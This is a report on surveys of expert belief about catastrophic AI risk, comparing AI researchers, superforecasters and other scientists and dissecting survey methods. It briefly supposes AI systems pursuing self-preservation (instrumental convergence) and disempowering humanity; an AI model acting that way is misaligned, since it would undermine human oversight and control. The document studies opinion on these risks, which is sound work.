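# What Scientists Outside Machine Learning Believe About Catastrophic AI Risk: The Survey Evidence

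## What these surveys measure and who counts as a scientist outside machine learning

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will kill a large part or all of humanity, or leave people alive but permanently without control over their future. No such event has happened, so nobody can calculate its likelihood from past cases, and public debate relies heavily on what experts believe. For about a decade, researchers have surveyed specialists in machine learning, the methods by which computers learn from data and the basis of today's AI systems. They have much less often surveyed scientists in other fields, such as economists, physicists, biologists, and people who study nuclear war or the climate.

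Both sides of the argument appeal to scientific opinion, but they mostly cite people in AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability that AI ends in disaster, informally called "p(doom)", from eight well-known figures who work on AI or its dangers. The estimates run from 10% to 99.9%, and the paper treats them as a reason to take the danger seriously. People who think the danger is exaggerated can point to Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher whose estimate is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Even an economics paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), takes its range of estimates from LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, none of whom is an economist.

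There are decent reasons to survey scientists outside machine learning too. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and they concede that these people are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that will shape what AI does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* adds that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. A catastrophe would also involve economies, armies, laboratories and governments, which other disciplines study. However, an economist or a biologist may know little about the AI systems themselves and may be repeating press coverage. Surveys can show whether insiders and outsiders disagree, and by how much, but they can't determine which group's gaps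 in knowledge matter more.

### Polls, probabilities and signatures

Evidence about what scientists believe comes from opinion polls, from elicited probabilities and from signatures on public statements.

An opinion poll asks people whether they agree with a claim, how they feel about something, or which worries they would pick from a list. In a 2026 poll by the journal *Nature*, almost 48% of the 1,907 scientists who answered felt negative towards AI, 30% felt positive and 22% neutral, as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Polls like this can cheaply gather useful information about mood from thousands of people, including those who would refuse to name a probability. But they are very weak evidence of what scientists believe about catastrophe, because a scientist who dreads a flood of fabricated papers and one who dreads extinction would both count as negative. Positive answers are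 just as hard to interpret. Among the AI researchers who told Grace and colleagues that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

Questions about "concern" are also ambiguous. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved, and noted that a respondent might rate a scenario highly because it would be especially disastrous, because it was especially likely, or both. They could not tell which from the answers. Lists add a simpler problem, because respondents can't choose a danger that the pollster left off.

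To elicit a probability, a researcher asks respondents for a numerical estimate of the chance that an event will happen by a given date. Researchers can compare these estimates across groups and years, and can score them once the date has passed. But giving such estimates takes a skill that most scientists never practise. A probability of 1% is ten times as high as 0.1%, yet both may feel like "very unlikely" to the person choosing between them, and some respondents will not have had a number in mind before being asked. An elicited probability therefore measures a respondent's belief, perhaps one formed on the spot, rather than the risk itself.

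Signing a public statement is different from answering a survey. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) includes the statement, with its more than 350 signatories, in a table of assessments of "the level of risk", next to a philosopher's numerical probabilities and the median answer from a survey of 738 AI experts. But the statement doesn't give a level of risk, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign it in good conscience, and so can someone who puts it at 50%. Signatories are named, so anyone can look up their fields and careers. However, the list doesn't show what share of scientists agree, because scientists who disagreed are missing from it along with those who never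 saw the text and those who never sign anything.

### What a probability refers to

Of the three kinds of evidence, only elicited probabilities directly measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is, and they mean little unless the reader knows which event respondents were asked about.

In the main forecasting studies, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today means over 800 million people. The largest tournament on the subject, held in 2022, defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. The choice of threshold greatly affects the answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert in that tournament gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, counting all causes and not just AI.

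Other studies use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses could qualify as catastrophic, which makes the threshold for deaths about 800 times lower than the tournament's. Under this definition, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes over the next five years, which sounds much more alarming than anything in the tournament.

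Permanent loss of human control is harder to place on the same scale because it need not involve any deaths. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". If AI systems irreversibly took over every important decision but kept people alive and even prosperous, a respondent could count that as severe disempowerment, though it would be neither a catastrophe nor an extinction by the definitions above. A forecaster can therefore give disempowerment a higher probability than catastrophe without contradiction, and an estimate for the combined question doesn't provide a precise probability for either part. Summaries often omit this distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, reports an answer from the same survey simply as "extinction risk".

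A risk estimate depends on which causes it counts as well as on how large the catastrophe must be. The forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, and *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes about 3 percentage points of that to AI. The 5% total equals the AI researchers' median in Grace and colleagues' survey, but it concerns a different event with more causes. To avoid this confusion, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked its panel two questions about the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, one covering any cause and the other covering only deaths that result directly from AI.

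Respondents do not always give higher estimates when a question covers a longer period, even though that leaves more time for things to go wrong. Grace and colleagues asked one random group of researchers a question with no deadline and another group the same question limited to the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% in both groups. The researchers may think that a disaster, if it comes at all, will come within a century, or many of them may have paid little attention to the deadline.

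Some forecasts are conditional, meaning they assume that something else happens first, such as rapid AI progress. If a biologist sees a 10% chance of catastrophe given rapid progress, and a 20% chance of rapid progress, that scenario adds only 2 percentage points to the biologist's overall estimate. Quoting the 10% without the condition overstates that estimate. The same problem arises with dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, skilled generalist forecasters gave a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms top professionals in mainly non-physical work, assuming it arrives this century. They gave an 80% chance that it will arrive this century. Together, these forecasts imply about a 40% chance of arrival by 2047, not 50%.

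Two survey results are not necessarily comparable just because the questions match. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked people at a Harvard event on the subject nearly the same question that Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers. Before the event began, the attendees' mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, so their answers don't represent any profession.

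### Median and mean

Estimates of AI risk are heavily skewed, with many people giving very low numbers and a few giving very high ones. The choice of average therefore matters more than it does for people's heights.

If five respondents answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 60%, the median, or middle answer, is 1%, and the mean is about 13.2%. Four of the five gave less than half that mean, and the respondent who said 60% accounts for 12 of its 13.2 percentage points. If that person said 10% instead, the mean would fall to about 3.2% and the median would stay at 1%. The median has the opposite weakness, because it would stay at 1% even if the two most worried respondents both said 99%.

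For the 100-year version of their question, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. An article citing the median and another citing the mean may seem to describe different surveys, even though both figures come from the same 655 people. The median better represents the typical respondent. The mean gives full weight to the minority with high estimates, which someone deciding how much to spend on prevention may reasonably want. Comparing one group's median with another group's mean is misleading.

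### Who counts as outside

A scientist outside machine learning is a researcher whose field is not the building or study of AI systems. Researchers in other fields who use AI tools still count, and excluding them would rule out many scientists. *How generative AI is shaping research software development and maintenance* (Besser, Jensen and Katz, 2026) found that 29% of the researchers surveyed at one American university had already used generative AI for research in late 2024. An economist who models AI's effect on wages also counts, because they study the economy, as does a nuclear specialist who worries about AI in military command or a climate scientist who uses a neural network to predict rainfall.

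AI researchers are easier to identify than scientists outside the field. Grace and colleagues counted anyone who had published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. No equivalent list exists for other scientists, and a respondent's stated discipline is a poor substitute. *Generative artificial intelligence usage by researchers at work* (Dorta-González, López-Puig and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from *Nature*'s earlier poll of 2023. About 48% of respondents said that their research directly involved studying or developing AI, yet only 11.6% gave computing or information science as their field. Even if all 191 computing researchers were among the 48%, at least some 600 of the other 1,458 respondents were too, or about four in ten of the biomedical researchers, engineers, physicists and others who would count as outsiders by discipline.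 Results for the whole sample therefore combine the views of people who work on AI with those of people who don't, and separating them requires the raw data.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a poll from the early 2010s that did ask experts for their home discipline. Of the 170 who answered, 107 were computer scientists, 10 came from mathematics or physics, and 3 came from biology, physiology or neuroscience. Thirteen natural scientists and mathematicians are too few to represent their fields. They may not have been outsiders to AI either, since the respondents as a whole rated their technical expertise in AI at 6.26 on average, on a scale from 0 to 9.

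### Superforecasters as a second comparison

AI researchers are the natural group to compare with outside scientists, but they know more about AI and have also chosen to make a career of it, so either difference could explain a gap between the two groups' estimates. Superforecasters are a useful additional comparison. They are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. A typical superforecaster has no more special training in AI than a biologist or physicist, but has long practice in making numerical forecasts and scores that measure their accuracy, which most biologists and physicists lack.

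*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared such generalists with specialists in the 2022 tournament and found the specialists more pessimistic, above all about the long-run threat from AI. If scientists outside machine learning give estimates close to the AI researchers', a lack of AI training cannot on its own explain why superforecasters give low numbers. If their estimates are close to the superforecasters', practice in forecasting looks less important, since the scientists reached similar figures without it.

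However, superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, and no one has a track record of forecasting the end of civilisation. Even on 38 of the tournament's own short-run questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute scored for *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

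## What AI researchers say, as the comparison group

The usual benchmark for comparing outside scientists with AI researchers comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research organisation whose lead researcher is Katja Grace. In these surveys, published AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an outcome about as bad as human extinction. But other teams have asked AI researchers different questions and got the impression that few of them think much about extinction. Some of the people AI Impacts invited to take part also believe it asked the wrong questions. This makes it harder to say how worried AI researchers are, and therefore whether economists or biologists are less worried.

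### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions each time. In 2022 it invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 took part (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues added three conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose contact details they could find, around 20,000 people. About 15% responded, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's October 2025 defence of the method. The team offered respondents $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that opinions about risk would not affect who took part.

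For the best-known result, respondents had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The survey's example of an extremely bad outcome was human extinction. In 2022 the median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 14%, and 48% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. In 2023 the median was again 5%, but the mean fell to 9% and the share giving at least 10% fell to 38%.

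It is a little surprising that the researchers became slightly less pessimistic on this measure, because they also came to expect the technology sooner. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, and their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. The larger pool of invitees probably doesn't explain the drop in pessimism, because authors from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

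AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) notes that the 5% figure does not mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster. Individual answers varied widely. In 2022, 9% of respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were at least 50% likely, up from 3% in 2016. On average, though, the 2022 respondents gave good outcomes a 50% probability and bad ones 31%. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad, and 64% gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

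Because "extremely bad" is vague, the team also asked directly about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question, and in 2023 between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Only about 150 people answered each version in 2022, compared with 655 to 1,321 in 2023, so the 2023 results are much more reliable. Some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster, which AI Impacts treats as some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of this probability.

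Zhang and colleagues found a lower figure in a 2019 survey of a similar group. They invited 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 took part. The survey used the same five outcomes, and Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. Since two surveys of researchers from the same conferences can differ this much, outsiders with a median of 2% or 3% are not clearly less worried than AI researchers.

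The figures are also getting old. In October 2025, AI Impacts still described the results of its 2024 survey as "coming soon", so its latest published answers were from October 2023. A comparison with outsiders' answers from 2026 is therefore between different years as well as different people.

### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In particular, some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts.

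Dietterich is right that the best-known question in the AI Impacts survey assumes high-level machine intelligence will exist. A researcher who doubts that it ever will would therefore enter a higher number than their overall estimate of the risk from it. Some researchers may have such doubts. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), only 51% of the AI researchers surveyed agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey left the term undefined, but it usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Dietterich's objection is a good reason to treat answers to the best-known question as conditional forecasts. It doesn't explain away the 5% median, however, because the direct questions about extinction refer only to "future AI advances", and their medians were no lower.

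Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, or what the AI could do and when. This is a real weakness, because two respondents could both enter 5% while one imagines an engineered pandemic and the other a slow loss of control over governments and companies. One version of the extinction question does specify a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, but not how events would unfold. Van Erven also called such notions of extinction a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent problems. That may be a fair complaint about how people use the results, but it has no bearing on whether researchers hold the beliefs they reported.

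Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She thought the subject deserved at least one survey, though not to the exclusion of everything else. Critics had also noted that AI Impacts received money from backers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has increasingly focused on the dangers of AI. Grace pointed out that she had written a prominent piece on the counterarguments to AI-driven extinction. AI Impacts adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, to attract people with no special interest in the subject.

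Grace and her critics both doubt that the forecasts are very accurate. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Grace writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and calls them rough estimates. An inconsistency in the 2023 answers supports this caution. In respondents' combined forecast, machines have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but do not reach a 50% chance of being able to automate every occupation until 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and her colleagues say they do not know why there is a gap.

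The remaining disagreement is whether such opinions are worth collecting when nobody can vouch for their accuracy. Grace argues that policymakers have to act on guesses about the future anyway. She also argues that the surveys disproved an earlier claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. I find the second argument more relevant here, since a study of what scientists believe doesn't require those beliefs to be correct.

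### Asking for worries instead of probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues, a team at University College London (UCL), reject the forecasting approach. They object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, when the evidence on a new technology is normally uncertain. They also think that asking for a probability hides the diversity of opinion among scientists and prevents respondents from describing the risk in their own way. Karanam writes for the same team in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers' answers are valuable as evidence of how the people closest to AI perceive its risks, not as predictions.

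The complaint about hidden diversity seems to me fairer as a criticism of the headlines than of AI Impacts, which publishes the whole spread of answers. The complaint about privileged access is stronger. If AI researchers have no special ability to foresee a catastrophe, a biologist's estimate is not wrong just because it differs from theirs. The UCL team also cites work in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed. If so, scientists in neighbouring fields might hold firmer views than AI researchers, in either direction. The team's results cannot test this because they compare AI researchers with the British public, not with other scientists.

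O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 papers from four AI-related categories of the preprint server arXiv and emailed 99,516 of their authors, chosen at random. The survey was open for a month from 20 June 2024, and respondents were not paid. About 7,600 people started it, which gives the published response rate of 7.6%. The team analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4.3% of the people invited. AI Impacts criticises the low response rate and the exclusion of a fifth of the completed surveys. The team says it kept only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked "yes" on the consent form.

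This was a broader group than the AI Impacts respondents. It included social scientists who study AI, and scientists and engineers from other fields who use AI methods. Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and another 20% said "somewhat". A physicist who had co-written one machine-learning paper could have received an invitation, so the sample probably includes some scientists whom this report would count as outside machine learning.

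Most respondents (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed or roughly equalled its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. The team then asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%), and existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%.

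Several neighbouring categories may contain related fears. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and remain under human control, accounted for 4.0% of answers, advanced AI for 2.0%, unspecified fears about safety for 1.6% and disempowerment for 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 12% of answers. But someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus might well have been counted under malicious use, so the categories do not neatly separate catastrophes from lesser harms.

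The subtitle of Karanam's article, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far, because the question recorded only each person's greatest worry. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about fake news, because fake news is already here. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey showed much the same pattern. Of the eleven scenarios, the spread of false information worried the most people, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Yet the median respondent also gave a 5% chance to outcomes like extinction.

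The two surveys are therefore compatible. The UCL survey also shows that few AI researchers bring up extinction unprompted, which the AI Impacts survey could not have shown. Among respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think so.

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which may capture the general mood better than a probability or a single worry. Bao and colleagues classified 40.9% of the scientists as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the public.

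### The "nuclear-level catastrophe" poll

Another widely quoted figure is that about a third of AI researchers fear a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. It comes from a 2022 poll of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Michael and colleagues asked them whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could cause a disaster before 2100 "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who answered, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed, according to Grace and colleagues. The poll had 327 respondents, about 5% of the target population of 6,323.

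Researchers can agree that something is plausible without expecting it to happen. Two researchers who both put the chance at 1% could give opposite answers because they interpret "plausible" differently. The statement also covers more than AI systems that escape human control, so someone might agree because they fear that a faulty automated warning system will start a nuclear war.

Press coverage left out much of this. Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, wrote that 36% of researchers were warning of such an event, and attributed the poll to Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, whose annual report had only reported someone else's results. The poll shows that a sizeable minority in one part of AI would not dismiss the idea, but it can't be converted into a probability to compare with the 5%.

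### Familiarity with AI safety

AI researchers may disagree so widely partly because some of them have never come across the arguments for concern. Severin Field investigated this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9%, or roughly ten people, worked on AI safety. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

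Field asked how well respondents knew several ideas from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of it. Respondents who were less familiar with the idea were more likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

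The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.40 to −0.05, so the true relationship could be moderate or close to zero. This interval also rests on the generous assumption that the respondents were a random sample.

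How Field found the safety researchers matters a lot, because most of them came from a single AI safety fellowship programme, where people learn the field's terms and are likely to be worried already. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the safety researchers averaged 1.57 and the academics 3.27. If the ten or so safety researchers also rated their familiarity two points higher than everyone else did, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 1.3, the gap between the groups alone would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2 between familiarity and agreement, even if familiarity made no difference among the other hundred respondents.

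The correlation also doesn't establish whether reading about AI safety makes people worried or worried people are more likely to read about it. In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and measured their opinions before and after. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the texts had any effect, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. The experiment doesn't refute Field's explanation either, because a few minutes of reading doesn't make someone knowledgeable about a subject.

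If he is right, economists and biologists should be less worried than AI researchers, since most of them have probably encountered these ideas even less often. But low estimates from outsiders would not prove him right, because they would fit just as well with the view that AI researchers exaggerate their field's importance.

### Signs of change since 2024

AI has advanced a great deal since these surveys, and researchers' views may have changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published in November 2026, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. This looks like a shift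 towards caution, but the questions were different, and a researcher can want a slowdown for many reasons other than fear of extinction.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They say many leading AI researchers expect AI to change the world more than any previous technological revolution, because it could automate AI research and so speed up its own progress. Interviews with 25 prominent people help show how researchers reason, but they cannot provide a new median for the profession.

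Individual researchers have continued to give public estimates. In September 2026 a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Many AI researchers had given similar estimates in AI Impacts' survey three years earlier, when between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparably bad.

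## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) appears to be the only study in which AI experts, experts in other dangers, including biological and nuclear ones, and superforecasters answered the same question about extinction from AI at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

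The tournament's experts on dangers other than AI are its closest match to scientists outside machine learning, but the Institute's headline results don't include a separate AI estimate for them. The public data only slightly narrow the range in which that estimate could fall.

### How the tournament worked

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with one of the tournament's organisers. Karger, an economist, explained that most earlier estimates of these risks came from individuals. The best known were in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who had no special training in most of the dangers it covers. Other estimates could not be compared because their definitions differed so much. Karger's team wanted many people from several fields to answer the same questions, partly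 to see whether specialists worry more about their own subject than other specialists do.

The tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts (some accounts swap the two figures). The Forecasting Research Institute looked for experts by advertising and by contacting organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories. According to a passage from the working paper quoted under the Institute's announcement, two analysts then sorted the applicants into fields by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements after a group discussion. The tournament's "AI experts" had therefore not necessarily published at a leading machine-learning conference, whereas respondents to the AI Impacts surveys had.

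Participants worked through four stages. They first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts from all fields, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with one another. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants also wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

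All participants had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe, whatever their field, so even a nuclear specialist gave a probability for AI and an AI expert gave one for nuclear war. Participants also received a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions on topics like AI spending and the state of democracy.

The team spent about six months on definitions. Participants estimated the chances of AI causing extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) and catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dead within five years) by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Neither question covers a future in which people survive but lose control to machines, so participants who most feared that outcome could not record that concern in their answers.

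Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward the forecasters for accuracy. For questions about dates after 2030, the Institute therefore rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for good written arguments. These rewards encouraged participants to study opposing views, but reciprocal scoring doesn't directly test their own estimates.

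Participants did far more work than survey respondents usually do. One of them, commenting on the Institute's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. The same person found most teammates' notes hard to read and waited a week or more for feedback from a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous people. The answers are probably more considered than those in a ten-minute poll, but the debate was patchier than the four-stage design suggests. Karger and colleagues report that it also changed few minds.

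### The estimates for AI

The median chances of human extinction caused by AI were as follows.

| Extinction from AI by | AI experts | Superforecasters | AI experts' median as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | about 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | about 8 |

The gap between the two groups is largest for 2030 as a ratio, but largest for 2100 in percentage points. The typical AI expert put the risk at one in 5,000 by 2030 and 3% by 2100, while the typical superforecaster put it at one in a million and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points is more useful for most purposes, since a disagreement between two tiny risks rarely affects a decision. A government that believed the experts' 2100 estimate might well act differently from one that believed the superforecasters'.

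The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. The experts' estimate was less than six times the superforecasters', a somewhat smaller ratio than for extinction, but the gap of almost ten percentage points was much wider.

The AI experts' 3% is close to the 5% median for "extremely bad" outcomes in the AI Impacts survey of the same year. The AI Impacts question was conditional and had no deadline, so the difference of two percentage points means little, but the similarity suggests that the tournament's AI experts were not very unusual for their field.

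Superforecasters considered nuclear war more likely than AI to kill over 10% of humanity by 2100 (medians of 4% and 2.13%), but they considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38% and 0.074%). Dividing these medians suggests that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with about one nuclear catastrophe in 54. For the AI experts, the figure for AI was one in four. These ratios give only a rough idea of what individuals believed.

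Many participants thought extinction unlikely because it would be hard to kill the last few thousand people. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples alone number about ten thousand, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. This argument is strong for nuclear war, which would probably leave remote populations alive. It is weaker for an AI system that keeps pursuing people after the initial disaster, although several teams doubted that any AI would have a reason to do so.

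Experts and superforecasters both put the probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a geological record, at about 0.004%. For nuclear extinction, the nuclear experts' estimate was about seven times the superforecasters'. The experts therefore did not give higher numbers for everything, a possibility Karger told Rodriguez and Harris he had wondered about beforehand. Their higher estimates for AI and nuclear war can't come entirely from a general habit of overstating small probabilities, though they could still come from overstating them where there is little evidence.

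The 6% median for extinction by 2100 covers every cause and comes from experts in all fields, but it is easy to mistake for an AI estimate. The AI experts' estimate of extinction from AI was 3%, half as high. Karger himself correctly gave 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% early in the interview, but later gave the all-cause figures, 6% and 1%, as estimates for AI.

Superforecasters made AI a priority despite their low estimates of the risk. Before and after the tournament, participants said how they would divide among different risks an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk. Scientists outside machine learning who put the risk from AI at a fraction of a per cent might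 also support work on it, so their probabilities alone would be a poor guide to the policies they favour.

### Disagreement within the groups

Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, analysed 163 answers to the question about AI-caused extinction by 2100. Grilo gives the results as annual risks, which are converted here to risks over the whole period. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to about 37%. The highest answer was 92%, and the lowest above zero was one in 100 billion.

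Seven people, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. Grilo considers such answers unreasonable, because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but supposes that these people meant an extremely small chance, which seems likely. Ten people also gave zero for nuclear extinction and nine for extinction from natural causes, so rounding down was not limited to people who dismissed AI risk. Seven zeros among 163 answers have little effect on the median. They matter more for the geometric mean, which is calculated by multiplying the answers together, so a single zero makes it zero.

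AI experts disagreed among themselves too. All but two of the 29 gave probabilities for 2100 between roughly one in a thousand and near certainty. Their answers for 2030 varied even more, with the highest about ten billion times the lowest. The 15 general existential-risk experts, who study threats to humanity without specialising in one, agreed more closely about 2100, but their answers still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred.

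Some of this variation matters less than the ratios suggest. Two superforecasters who answer one in a million and one in a billion are a thousandfold apart, but both think AI will almost certainly not cause extinction. Answers this small can also depend heavily on whether a question asks for percentages or odds, as the Forecasting Research Institute found with members of the public. Two AI experts who answer 1% and 50% disagree far more seriously, though their estimates are only fiftyfold apart. AI experts as a group were more worried than superforecasters, but they varied so much that an individual's estimate is hard to predict from their expertise alone.

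### What experts in other fields thought about AI

In the tournament, a non-domain expert is an expert answering questions about a field other than their own. For AI, the non-domain experts are the specialists in nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate change. Their answers would show whether scientists without AI training give estimates closer to those of the AI experts (about 3%) or the superforecasters (about 0.4%).

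Neither the Institute's announcement nor the headline results in Karger's interview include a median for these specialists' views on AI, pooled or by field. The published comparisons are mostly between superforecasters and specialists in the risk in question, such as nuclear experts on nuclear war and AI experts on AI. People who cite the tournament's "domain experts" on AI are therefore citing AI experts, not scientists from other fields.

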